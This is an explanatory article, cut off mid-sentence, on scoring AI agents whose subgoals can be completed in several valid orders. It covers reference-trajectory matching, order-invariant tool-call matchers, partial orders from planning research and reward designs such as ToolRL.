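# Order-Invariant and State-Based Matching for Agent Tasks with Commutative Subgoals

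## Why one reference trajectory misjudges a task with several correct orders

Order-invariant matching and state-based matching are methods for judging an AI agent on a task whose parts it can finish in more than one order. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works through a task one action at a time, such as clicking a button, typing into a field or calling another piece of software. A common and easy way to judge an agent is to compare its actions with those of one recorded success. But an agent that does everything right in a different order loses marks under that comparison, and both methods are meant to avoid this.

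### Agents, trajectories and matchers

A *state* is the condition of the agent's surroundings at one moment, including which page is open, what is in the shopping basket, and whether the user has logged in. An *action* moves the surroundings from one state to the next. The agent often sees only part of the state, typically a screenshot. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training agents to operate graphical interfaces, therefore distinguishes what the agent sees, the observation, from the underlying state. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with its actions and the states they led to.

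*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion. A *subgoal* is a condition the agent must bring about on the way to that state. One subgoal may take several actions (setting a delivery address means opening a form, typing and saving), but the counting below treats each subgoal as a single step.

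A *reference trajectory* is a successful trajectory, recorded or written by people or by a model, that testers compare other trajectories against. A *matcher* is the rule that compares them and returns a score or a verdict. A *step reward* is a matcher's output for a single step when it is used as a training signal.

### Why developers compare agents with demonstrations

The obvious way to test a purchase is to check whether the right goods are on their way to the right address. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, can use that test directly by giving the agent 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. But the agent gets this reward only once, after its last action, and the reward doesn't indicate which actions earned it. Chen and colleagues surveyed six areas of research and found in all of them that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks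 get longer, and that researchers respond by building denser signals for individual steps.

*ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that gives every action in a trajectory the same credit. Training therefore reinforced unreasonable actions, which made up about 40% of the actions in successful trajectories (41.6% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 39.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop). The figure is probably a little high, because "unreasonable" here means absent from a graph of earlier successes, and in one of the paper's examples a new but valid action gets that label. Still, useless actions can hurt performance. In one household task, the researchers added four of them to the history that the model could see, without changing the actual state, and successes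 fell from 41 in 50 continuations to 29 in 50.

On hard tasks, the outcome reward may provide no learning signal, because every attempt fails and earns zero. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) address this with a step reward. The model proposes the next step of an expert's solution, and a text-comparison routine scores the proposal against the expert's step as 2M/T, where M is the length of the passages they share and T is their combined length. The model can then earn partial credit even when all its complete attempts would fail. The researchers applied the method to mathematics problems and software-engineering agents.

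The other reason is that watching an agent live takes constant human attention. *Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset of recorded phone use, introduced a matcher for single actions to avoid this. The paper describes the matcher as reproducible and less labor-intensive, but "at the expense of accuracy".

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still follow this practice in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. They collected 16,080 demonstrated tasks from 674 Chinese Android apps and use the recorded actions for both training and testing. In training, a predicted action gets one point if its type is right (a click where the annotator clicked) and a second if the details match, such as a click inside the box drawn around the annotator's target. At each step in testing, the model receives the recorded screen and history and predicts an action. It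 then continues from the next recorded screen, whatever it predicted.

### A purchase with six correct orders

An online purchase might have five subgoals: log in (L), add a book to the basket (A), add a pen (B), set the delivery address (S) and pay (P). The agent must log in first and pay last. It can do the other three in any order because each pair *commutes*, meaning that either can come first and the result is the same. Real test environments have this structure too. Ding and colleagues point out that in WebShop an agent must open the product page before it buys, but can choose size and colour in either order.

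Five subgoals can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. Because L must come first and P last, only the middle three can move, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 valid orders. If the annotator recorded L A B S P, exact matching accepts only that one of the six. With five free subgoals in the middle instead of three, it would accept one valid order out of 120.

Partial scores reduce the penalty for a valid alternative order but don't remove it. The table shows how many of the five steps in each valid order match the reference. The middle column compares two finished trajectories position by position. The right-hand column follows the procedure of Qu and colleagues, in which the model continues from the recorded trajectory after every step. The counts in that column are based on the assumption that the agent keeps to its own order for the remaining steps.

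| Agent's order | Finished trajectories, place by place | Step by step along the reference |
|---|---|---|
| L A B S P | 5 | 5 |
| L A S B P | 3 | 4 |
| L B A S P | 3 | 4 |
| L B S A P | 2 | 4 |
| L S A B P | 2 | 3 |
| L S B A P | 3 | 3 |

All six rows describe runs that complete the task correctly, yet an agent that picked among the valid orders at random would average 60% on the first measure and about 77% on the second. Agents that tend to handle the address early score lowest on the second measure, only because this annotator handled it late.

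Strict matchers of this kind are in use today. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing framework for agents written in Java, compares the names of the software tools an agent called with an expected list. In strict mode, any difference is a failure. Relaxed mode allows extra calls between the expected ones but still requires the listed order. If each subgoal had its own tool, L B A S P would fail in both modes, and in relaxed mode the error code would report a missing tool even though the agent had called all five. The paper states that the validator does not support partial-order traces, in which only some of the steps have a required order.

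### False rejection and false acceptance

A *false rejection* is a correct trajectory that the matcher marks down, and a *false acceptance* is an incorrect one that it passes. Over the 120 sequences of the purchase, exact matching makes five false rejections and no false acceptances. A matcher that only checks whether all five subgoals occurred, regardless of order, accepts all six valid orders but also all 114 invalid ones, including those in which the agent pays before putting anything in the basket.

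One matcher can make both mistakes. Suppose the shop has a single "add to basket" tool for books and pens alike. Because the sequence check in *AgentTrustCI* looks at tool names only, it would pass an agent that added the book twice and forgot the pen, while in strict mode it would still fail one that set the address before filling the basket. (The framework runs other checks as well, and one of them might catch the second book.)

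In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 recorded attempts from four benchmarks for tool-using agents. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. On one benchmark, τ²-Bench Retail, 11 of 112 verdicts were wrong, 8 of them false rejections and 3 false acceptances.

The audit shows that evaluators misjudge a good deal of work for many reasons, but it does not establish how much of that comes from requiring one order. The researchers list "trajectory lock-in" as a type of failure without reporting how many cases it accounts for, and the false rejection they describe most fully has nothing to do with order. In that case the agent took all five expected actions and left the database in the correct state, but failed because its reply did not contain the figure 1,628, which was itself the wrong answer to the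 user's question.

Older experiments suggest how much a single reference can distort scores. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) scored the same web agents twice on 90 tasks, once against recorded trajectories and once on live websites with a person judging the result. The main system completed 3.3% of tasks when scored against the recordings and 37.8% on live sites. The ranking also changed. Text-only GPT-4 scored 1.1% against the recordings, below the 4.4% of FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on demonstrations, but on live sites GPT-4 scored higher, 13.3% to 8.9%. The paper's explanation is that a task may have several viable plans and the reference captures only one.

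These agents are long out of date, but the flaw is in the evaluation method. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) concludes more generally that success measured against a single recorded trajectory is a lower bound on true success. The gap between the two also reflects factors other than order. Matching a recorded trajectory rules out using a different button that does the same job, and an agent on a live site can notice a mistake and correct it.

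Allowing a mistake or two works badly as a fix. When the 2024 experiment allowed one wrong step, FLAN-T5-XL's score against the recordings rose to 24.4%, nearly three times its success rate on live sites. In the purchase example, allowing one mismatch in the right-hand column of the table would accept the three orders that score 4 but still reject the two that set the address first. It would also pass an agent that followed the reference except for typing the wrong address.

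Some newer benchmarks include more than one correct option in the reference. *OpenCUA* (2025) lists several valid actions for each step by hand, and *AgentLens* (2026) merges several successful trajectories of the same task because a single trajectory "cannot represent the diversity of correct strategies".

### What false rejection does in training

A false rejection lowers the agent's score in a test, but in training it also changes what the agent does next time. Suppose the agent has just logged in, and the step reward is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other. GRPO samples a group of candidate actions from the same state, subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes candidates with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

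Suppose that in a group of eight candidates, four add the book, two add the pen and two set the address. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the four that add the book each receive +1 and the other four each receive −1, even though all eight are correct. After some updates, the group might contain six books, one pen and one address. The average is then 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the penalty for each remaining alternative grows to roughly −1.7. Paying straight after login, which is a real mistake, would earn the same zero reward as adding the pen, so the agent cannot learn the difference from the reward. If all eight candidates added the pen, every reward would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the step.

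Yang and colleagues describe this asymmetry in general terms. They say a match is reliable evidence that the action was good, but a mismatch is ambiguous because the demonstrated action is only one of those that would have worked. They argue that treating every mismatch as equally bad pushes the agent to "overfit the demonstrator's particular choice", which in the purchase means learning that books come before pens.

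*LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm fairly directly. The researchers used GRPO to further train a model with two billion parameters, comparing a reward for matching a single reference action with a reward for matching any action on a list that people had verified. On OSWorld, a benchmark of live desktop tasks, the model's success rate fell from 11.56% to 6.56% with the single reference and rose to 11.84% with the list. On the researchers' own benchmark, it fell from 55.88% to 52.94% with the single reference and rose to 60.58% with the list. The same mechanism applies to reordered subgoals and larger models, but the size of the effect may not carry over, because the model tested is small and the listed alternatives are mostly different ways of doing the same thing, such as double-clicking a file or selecting it and pressing Enter.

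### Relaxing the order or comparing states

One kind of remedy still compares actions but relaxes the order in which they must appear. The other compares the states that the agent reached. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents that call software tools, uses both. Its action reward is 1 if every required action occurs somewhere in the trajectory, in any order, with the right settings. Its state reward is 1 if the final state equals that of a correct solution.

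All six valid orders of the purchase would earn both rewards, but each family has its own difficulty. A matcher that ignores order needs another way to ensure that payment still comes last. Comparing final states requires an expected state that only real success produces, and the benchmark lacked such a state in one case from the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues. A user asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The attempt passed because the unchanged database matched the expected final state.

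## When two subgoals commute

To tell whether two subgoals commute without running them in both orders, a matcher's designer needs to know what each step requires and what it changes. Research on automated planning, which studies how to work out sequences of actions in advance, has described actions this way for decades, and most of the definitions below come from it.

### Preconditions and effects

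Planners describe a state as a list of variables with values, such as "logged in: yes" and "address saved: no". An action has *preconditions*, the values it needs before it can run, and *effects*, the values it sets. It leaves all other variables unchanged. *Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2011) uses this format, which also fits the purchase from the previous section.

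| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| L: log in | none | user logged in |
| A: add book | user logged in | book in basket |
| B: add pen | user logged in | pen in basket |
| S: set address | user logged in | address saved |
| P: pay | user logged in, address saved, at least one item in basket | items in basket become a paid order, basket empty |

Two actions *commute* in a given state if the agent can run them in either order from there and both orders end in the same state. L and S don't commute for a user who starts logged out, because the shop won't accept an address before login. B and P don't commute once the book is in the basket and the address is saved. The agent can add the pen and pay in either order, but paying first leaves the user with a paid book and an unpaid pen. A and S meet both conditions.

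### A test for commuting

Suppose the preconditions of two actions, *a* and *b*, both hold in the current state. There are three ways in which the order could still matter:

- *a* sets a variable to a value that *b* can't work with, so *b* can't follow *a*.
- *b* does the same to *a*.
- Both set the same variable to different values, so whichever runs last decides the result.

Two actions *a* and *b* commute if neither destroys what the other needs or produces. Each action's preconditions then still hold after the other runs, so the actions can run in either order. In both orders, each variable ends with the value that *a* or *b* gives it, or keeps its old value if neither sets it. B and P fail this test because B puts the pen in the basket and P takes it out.

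Xu and colleagues prove that the test is exact when every effect sets a fixed value, so actions that fail it never commute. With other effects, actions that do commute can fail the test. Spending €20 and €15 from a balance of €50 leaves €15 in either order. But if a designer writes the effects as "balance becomes 30" and "balance becomes 35", they seem to conflict, and a matcher using that description would reject one of two correct orders.

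Whether two subgoals commute also depends on which variables count as part of the state. If the shop stores the basket as a list, "book, pen" and "pen, book" are different states. States can also differ only in a timestamp or in which page is open. Under a strict comparison, hardly any subgoals would commute. A matcher therefore has to ignore some variables, which is safe only if neither the goal nor any later step depends on them.

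### Causal links and threats

Partial-order planning records why each step comes where it does. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026), a *causal link* connects a step that produces a fact to a later step that needs it. For example, logging in produces the fact "user logged in", which setting the address needs. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) describes a link as a commitment to make the fact true and another to keep it true until the later step has used it.

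A *threat* is a step that would undo the fact and could fall between the two linked steps. The planner removes the threat by placing that step before the producer or after the consumer. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) calls the first fix demotion and the second promotion. Islam and colleagues use the names the other way round.

Suppose the purchase also has the subgoals of emptying the basket of leftovers from an earlier visit (E) and logging out at the end (O). Logging out threatens every link that starts from L, so it has to come after payment. Placing it before L would also protect the links, but the user would still be logged in at the end. Emptying the basket threatens the links from A and B to P. It must come before A and B, because after payment the leftovers would be part of the order.

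Islam and colleagues label orderings by three reasons: a producer comes before its consumer (L before S), a consumer comes before a threat (P before O), and a threat comes before a producer (E before A).

Orderings caused by threats are easy to miss because the first step passes no output to the second. *GAP* (2025), in which a language model plans tool calls as a graph, draws an edge only where one sub-task needs another's output, and treats sub-tasks with no edge between them as independent. By that definition E and A are independent, even though running E second would delete the book.

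*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), a method for limiting which tools an agent sees at each step, models running a tool as only adding facts to the state. Adding two sets of facts gives the same result in either order, so any two tools that are both ready to run commute. This model describes lookups reasonably well, but it can't represent emptying a basket or spending money.

### Partial orders, valid orders and frontiers

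A set of "this before that" requirements is a *partial order* if no step comes before itself and if, whenever x comes before y and y before z, x also comes before z. Together, these two rules exclude loops. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states them for agent actions. A *dependency graph* shows the partial order as arrows and can leave out any arrow that follows from the others. The graph for the original purchase needs six arrows, from L to each of A, B and S, and from each of those to P. It can leave out the arrow from L to P because that requirement follows from the other six.

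A *valid order* is a sequence of all the subgoals that breaks no requirement; mathematicians call it a linear extension. The purchase has six valid orders. Islam and colleagues define a plan's *flex* as the share of subgoal pairs whose order is free. The purchase's five subgoals form ten pairs, and the order of seven is fixed, so its flex is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. A single recorded sequence has a flex of 0 because it fixes the order of every pair.

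The *frontier* is the set of unfinished subgoals whose prerequisites are all finished. In the purchase, it starts as L alone, becomes A, B and S after login, and shrinks to B and S once the book is in the basket. A complete sequence is valid exactly when each subgoal is in the frontier at the moment the agent finishes it.

Some sets of finished subgoals can never arise, such as a set that contains S but not L. Those that can arise contain every prerequisite of each of their members, and mathematicians call them order ideals. Five subgoals have 32 subsets, but only ten can arise in the purchase:

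- the empty set
- L alone
- L with one of A, B and S (three sets)
- L with two of them (three sets)
- L with all three
- all five subgoals.

Repeatedly swapping adjacent actions whose order is free can turn any valid order into any other. If the two actions in each swap commute in the state where they are swapped, no swap changes the end state, so all valid orders reach the same one. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of argument to move an action forward past the ones before it. The argument also applies to unfinished attempts. Once the agent has finished L, A and S, the state is the same whether the book or the address came first, so a matcher can record progress in the purchase as one of ten sets.

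### Counting the valid orders

The same sets can be used to count valid orders. The number of ways to reach a set is the sum of the ways to reach each smaller set formed by removing one subgoal that could have come last. In the purchase, there is one way to reach L alone, one way to reach each set of two, two ways to reach each set of three, and six ways to reach the set of four. Payment can only come after those four, so the total stays at six.

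Listing every valid order takes much more computation as the number of free subgoals grows. Ten subgoals with no requirements have 1,024 possible sets of completed subgoals and 3,628,800 valid orders. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting valid orders is #P-complete, as Dittmer and Pak (2018) recount in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets*. #P is the class of counting problems in which any proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and no known method solves one in time polynomial in the size of the input. Dittmer and Pak proved that counting valid orders is still #P-complete when no chain of requirements is longer than two subgoals.

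The standard method takes time that grows roughly as 2ⁿ for *n* subgoals. Oka (2026), in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n*, reduced this to about 1.791ⁿ. For 30 subgoals, ignoring smaller factors, this cuts the number of steps from about 1.07 billion to about 39 million. The survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) notes that even counting the possible sets of finished subgoals is #P-complete.

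A matcher that only has to accept or reject a trajectory can check each step against the frontier without counting anything, so none of this affects it much. Li and colleagues use this shortcut in a method that infers a partial order from past trajectories. They score each step as a choice from the frontier, which takes time polynomial in the number of steps and actions.

The hardness matters for a matcher that stores every valid order as a separate reference, or that calculates how likely a trajectory would be if all valid orders were equally likely. Even then, short tasks are manageable, because fifteen subgoals have at most 32,768 subsets, which a computer can work through almost instantly.

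### Why one step comes before another

A dependency graph shows that one step comes before another but not why, and the reason determines whether a matcher should enforce the order. The later step may need a state that the earlier one creates or data that it returns. A rule may require the order even though the environment doesn't enforce it, or the order may just be habit.

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents to make several tool calls at once, separates most of these cases in a graph of 50,011 tools. Three language models classified the relationship between pairs of tools, and a fourth broke ties. An edge is HARD if the later tool needs a value or a state that the earlier one produces. For example, fetching a cocktail recipe requires a value, the recipe's identifier, which another tool supplies, while adding a table to a document requires a state in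 which the document already exists. An edge is SOFT if the tools often appear in that order but the later one could run from the user's request alone.

The graph has 43,087 HARD edges and 104,416 SOFT ones, so about 71% of its edges are not requirements. Under the training reward, an agent's plan must list the HARD dependencies among its tools and follow them in its schedule, but listing SOFT ones is optional.

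Even a HARD edge may not apply to a particular task. In one of the paper's examples, a tool that finds nearby places needs exact coordinates, which another tool can compute from an address. If the user has already given the coordinates, the search can run first. The graph also has edges in both directions between 5,258 pairs of tools, which a partial order can't contain. Because the graph describes how tools relate in general, someone still has to work out which edges hold between the calls in a task.

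Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSkiller*, a system that generates simulated services and tasks for training agents, use three types of edge:

- *State dependencies*, such as logging in before a sensitive operation.
- *Information flow*, such as searching for a customer to get the identifier that the next tool needs.
- *Storyline flow*, which captures typical behaviour, such as viewing an item before adding it to the cart.

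Storyline edges connect tools where no hard constraint exists, which helps the system generate plausible tasks. A matcher that enforced these edges would wrongly reject some valid runs, such as one where the agent adds an item to the cart straight from the search results.

It is hard to tell from past behaviour whether an ordering is necessary or just habitual, and frequency alone can't show which. *SkillGraph* (2026) mines orderings from recorded agent trajectories. In one example, successful agents consistently call a tool that lists supported currencies before one that converts an amount. The conversion may need a currency code from the list, but a user who asks to convert USD to EUR has already supplied both codes.

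Rules that the environment doesn't enforce create the opposite problem. Suppose a company requires its agent to get the customer's consent before charging a card, but the payment tool works without it. Both orders can run, and if the database doesn't record the conversation, they end in the same state. The two steps then commute by the definition above, even though the company forbids one of the orders. A matcher that compares only final database states would pass an agent that charged the card first. The designer has to add the requirement by hand and check it against the record of actions.

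Another option is to build the rule into the environment. Sun and colleagues generate a policy document that lists each tool's preconditions, then translate it into the simulated server's code. Once the server rejects calls that break a rule, that rule is like any other precondition. Tools that change the database also get a "confirm" setting, so the agent can preview a change before committing it.

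An unnecessary requirement can make a matcher reject correct work, and a missing one can make it accept incorrect work. Li and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for software that executes an inferred graph. An extra dependency only reduces parallelism, but a missing one can let a step start too early and crash the run, so they prefer to include doubtful dependencies. That preference doesn't necessarily suit scoring, where an extra requirement penalizes correct work.

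### Shared resources and states that change the answer

Subgoals that use up the same resource are a harder case. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game based on Minecraft in which an agent can build a bridge in two ways. It can gather wood and iron and use a factory to make an iron bridge, or gather wood and grass and use a toolshed to make a rope bridge. Either workshop uses up the materials, and the model records only whether the agent has wood, not how much.

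The task needs only one bridge, but suppose another task required both. With one load of wood, the agent can use either workshop but not both. If it makes a second trip for wood, it can build the bridges in either order, so the two subgoals seem to commute. But their individual steps can't be freely reordered, because the agent must use the first load before it gathers the second.

The factory threatens the link from wood to toolshed, and the toolshed threatens the link from wood to factory. The planner can resolve this by finishing either the iron bridge or the rope bridge before gathering the second load of wood. Each choice gives a partial order with ten valid orders of the six steps, for 20 in total. No single partial order accepts exactly these 20, because any that accepts them all must also accept gathering wood twice and then using both workshops, which fails because the second workshop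 has no wood.

In a graphical interface, an agent can likewise set the address before or after adding the book, but if it opens the book's page while filling in the address form, it may lose what it has typed. Each subgoal is a block of actions that must stay together, so the agent can reorder only whole blocks.

Islam and colleagues compared methods that remove unnecessary orderings from existing plans, using 3,345 plans from 46 benchmark domains. Methods that group steps into blocks produced much more flexible plans than methods that search for the fewest possible orderings between single steps. A designer who derives requirements from individual clicks is therefore likely to impose more order than the subgoals need.

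Two subgoals may also commute in some states but not in others. Xu and colleagues give an example in which one action sets a variable to the value that another needs. If the variable already has that value, either action can come first. Similarly, a €30 bill and a €40 bill can be paid in either order from an account with €100, but if the account has only €50, paying either bill leaves too little for the other. A dependency graph is therefore valid for a particular starting state, and a matcher that reuses it for a different one can reject valid orders or accept invalid ones.

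### Calls that run at the same time

Two actions that commute give the same result in either order, but they may still be unsafe to run in parallel. Suppose adding an item means reading the basket, adding the item to the list and saving the new list. Adding the book and adding the pen commute. But if two parallel calls both read the empty basket, one saves a list with only the book, and the other then overwrites it with a list with only the pen.

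*S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating agents that share data, uses the term "structural race condition" for cases where two agents read the same version of some data and both save changes based on it, without the second agent rereading the data after the first has saved. Two calls that only read data can't cause this problem, so *CoAgent* (2026), which also coordinates agents working on shared data, distinguishes calls that read from calls that write.

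A partial order cannot express "in either order, but not at the same time". *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) therefore keeps a separate list of actions that must not overlap, alongside the ordering requirements and causal links. *GAP* uses only a graph, in which a missing edge means that two sub-tasks can run in parallel. A matcher may accept a faulty run if the log lists parallel calls one after another. For example, "add book, add pen" looks like a valid sequence even when the basket contains only the pen. Checking the resulting state would catch the error.

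### Alternatives, conditions and deadlines

In the original bridge task, the agent needs an iron bridge or a rope bridge. A single partial order can't express this choice because it requires every step it contains. One with all five actions would require both iron and grass, and both workshops. Varricchione and colleagues instead compute the set of all partial-order plans that reach the goal. The bridge task has two such plans, each with two valid orders, and a matcher can accept any trajectory that fits at least one plan. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions. A later section covers how the researchers use this set to train agents.

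Other extensions add time and conditions. *Conditional Timed Partial Orders* (Escobar and Lahijanian, 2026) describes a hospital robot that collects a triage report, then has a blood draw and an imaging scan done in either order. It then delivers the results to a physician and the patient's file to a social worker, also in either order. Without deadlines, the task has four valid orders.

A timed partial order adds clocks that certain events reset, and limits on the clock values at which other events may happen. Here the blood draw must happen within 15 minutes of collecting the report, and the delivery to the physician within 60. If the robot reaches the scan ten minutes after collecting the report and the blood draw ten minutes later, it has followed a valid order but missed the deadline for the blood draw. A matcher needs the times of events as well as their order to detect this.

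The conditional version, which Escobar and Lahijanian introduce, can also limit the time between two events that can happen in either order, for example by requiring the blood draw and the scan to happen within 20 minutes of each other. It can also make events depend on what happens during the task. If the robot passes near the cardiac wing, it must also pick up a heart recording and deliver it to a cardiologist within 15 minutes. Otherwise, those two events and their requirements do not apply, leaving an ordinary timed partial order.

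Because conditions can include "not", this format could also express the choice of bridges. It would require the steps for the iron bridge if the agent visits the factory, and the steps for the rope bridge otherwise. But it would wrongly reject an agent that walked through the factory on its way to building a rope bridge.

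## Comparing actions with their order ignored

The simplest way to stop penalizing valid orders is to compare the agent's actions with the reference while ignoring their order. This works better for tasks in which the agent only gathers information, such as the weather in several cities, than for tasks like the purchase, where payment must come last.

### Strict, unordered, superset and subset matching

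Most matchers of this kind compare *tool calls*. A tool call names a piece of software and gives values for its parameters, for example a weather tool with the city set to Paris. LangChain's *AgentEvals*, an open-source package for testing agents, has four modes:

- *Strict* requires the same calls in the same order, although the wording of messages may differ.
- *Unordered* requires the same calls in any order.
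- *Superset* requires every call in the reference and allows others.
- *Subset* allows only calls that are in the reference but doesn't require all of them.

The table applies these modes to the purchase. The reference is L A B S P, with one call per subgoal. T is an extra call that looks up delivery times.

| Agent's calls | Strict | Unordered | Superset | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L B A S P (pen before book) | fail | pass | pass | pass |
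| L A B S T P (extra lookup) | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| L A S P (pen forgotten) | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| P S B A L (everything backwards) | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Subset mode would pass even an agent that made no calls, so it is only useful alongside another check. Future AGI's *Trajectory Match* swaps LangChain's names "subset" and "superset", so its "subset" mode checks that every expected action appears in the agent's trajectory.

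By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if they use the same tool with the same arguments, so "SF" doesn't match "San Francisco". A tester can set the matcher to ignore arguments, allow missing or extra ones, or use a custom comparison for a particular tool.

### Calls that must happen twice

If the user wants two copies of the book and the shop's tool adds one at a time, the reference contains the same call twice. A *set* records only which calls occurred, so it holds that call once. A *multiset* also records how many times each one occurred.

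Future AGI's unordered mode compares trajectories as sets of actions. Its score is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of actions that appear in both trajectories divided by the number that appear in either. An agent that makes only one of the two "add book" calls scores 1/1, a perfect match. With multisets, it would score 1/2. The any-order matcher in *swink-agent-eval 0.7.9*, published on Docs.rs, has a similar flaw. It checks whether each expected call has a match somewhere in the agent's list but doesn't mark that match as used, so one call can satisfy two identical expectations.

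Comparing calls as sets also misses unwanted repeats, such as paying twice. Superset matching misses them too, even when it counts copies, because it allows extra calls. A multiset matcher that allows no extras would catch the second payment, but it would also fail an agent for harmlessly checking the weather twice. It seems sensible to require exact counts for tools that change something and to be more lenient with tools that only read.

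The choice of measure can change results a lot. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai et al., 2025) tested models on requests that needed several independent tools. When the requests were worded indirectly, Claude 3.7 chose exactly the right tools in 13.5% of cases, but its calls included an average of 55.4% of the required tools.

### The ToolRL reward

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models with a reward that gives partial credit when a call is only partly right. It pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls and adds three scores:

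- *Tool names:* the Jaccard overlap between the set of tool names in the agent's calls and the set in the reference, from 0 to 1.
- *Parameter names:* the same overlap for the parameter names in each pair of calls, added up over all pairs.
- *Parameter values:* one point for each reference parameter that has the same value in the paired call.

The highest possible total, S, is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of parameters in those calls. R is the total under the one-to-one pairing that gives the most points. The correctness reward is 6·R/S − 3, which ranges from −3 to 3. A separate reward adds 1 if the output has the required format.

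Suppose the reference lists a weather call for Paris and then one for Rome, and the agent makes the same two calls in reverse order within one turn. Each call has one parameter, the city, so S = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The table compares this agent with some others.

| Agent's calls | Tool names | Parameter names | Values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, Paris, with the best pairing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
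| Rome, Paris, paired by position | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Paris only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Paris, Paris | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Paris, Rome, Berlin | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Comparing by position would give the correct agent 0.6, the same score as an agent that never asks about Rome. The best pairing gives the correct agent the full 3. The last row shows a gap in the published formula. An extra call does not lower the score if it uses a tool that the reference also uses, because the tool names form a set and the other two scores count only reference calls.

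Models trained with this reward scored 17% higher than the original models on the paper's benchmarks and 15% higher than models fine-tuned on examples.

The reward can also give credit for the wrong tool. If the reference looks up order A1842 and the agent cancels it, the tool names don't overlap, but the parameter and its value do. R is 2, S is 3, and the agent earns +1. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing arguments only when the tool name is right. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which trains on ToolRL's data, has a similar rule.

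When Liu and colleagues replaced their reward with ToolRL's, accuracy on API-Bank, a test of tool calling, fell from 72.19% to 65.33%. But the two rewards also differ in how they pair calls and in how much partial credit they give, so the drop doesn't show how much the rule about tool names contributed.

### Finding the best pairing

The number of possible pairings grows as fast as the number of ways to order free subgoals. The Hungarian (Kuhn–Munkres) algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. *Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) gives its running time as proportional to n³ for n items on each side.

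The algorithm can find the complete pairing that loses the fewest points. It gives every call a number, so that the two numbers in any pair never add up to more than the points that pair loses. Since a complete pairing uses every call once, it must lose at least the sum of all the numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until it can build a complete pairing from pairs whose numbers add up to exactly the points they lose. That pairing loses exactly the sum of all the numbers, so no other complete pairing loses fewer points.

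### Order still matters between turns

ToolRL ignores the order of calls only within a turn. Its training data specify the correct calls for each turn, and the reward compares the agent's calls in that turn with them. In the purchase, suppose the agent has just logged in and the reference's next turn contains only the call that adds the book. Adding the book scores +3. Adding the pen scores +1, because the tool and parameter name are right but the value is wrong. Setting the address scores −3, the same as trying to pay immediately. The reward therefore still penalizes valid orders unless the reference puts the interchangeable calls in the same turn.

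Other matchers ignore turn boundaries. In LangChain's example of unordered matching, the reference has the weather and events calls in one message, while the agent makes them in two and still passes. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that handle images as well as text, groups calls by tool and pairs them one to one across the whole trajectory, so a corrected call can match after an earlier attempt went wrong.

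How calls are divided into turns can affect the score even when calls are matched regardless of order. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases 30% of its tool score on whether the agent makes the same number of calls in the first step as the reference. If the reference has calls for Paris and Rome in one step and the agent makes them in two, the agent gets 0.7 out of 1, even if every call is right. A trajectory needs at least 0.9 to count as successful, so this one would be wrongly rejected. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their score may under-reward valid alternative sequences.

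### Greedy pairing

A *greedy* matcher goes through the reference calls one at a time, pairs each with one of the agent's calls, and never revises a pairing. This is simpler than finding the best overall pairing, but it can reject a correct set of calls.

Suppose the reference contains two calls for the weather in Paris, the first without a date and the second for Saturday. The designer allows extra arguments so that the agent can also specify Celsius. The agent makes both calls but asks about Saturday first. A greedy matcher that takes the first acceptable call pairs the undated reference call with the agent's Saturday call, treating the date as an extra argument. The only call left for the Saturday reference has no date, so the matcher rejects the trajectory. A matcher that uses optimal assignment pairs each call with its exact counterpart and accepts the trajectory.

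If calls match only when they are identical, greedy pairing can't cause this error, because any two calls that match the same reference call are interchangeable. Greedy pairing can still lower the score of a partly correct set.

Training papers from 2026 pair calls in several ways:

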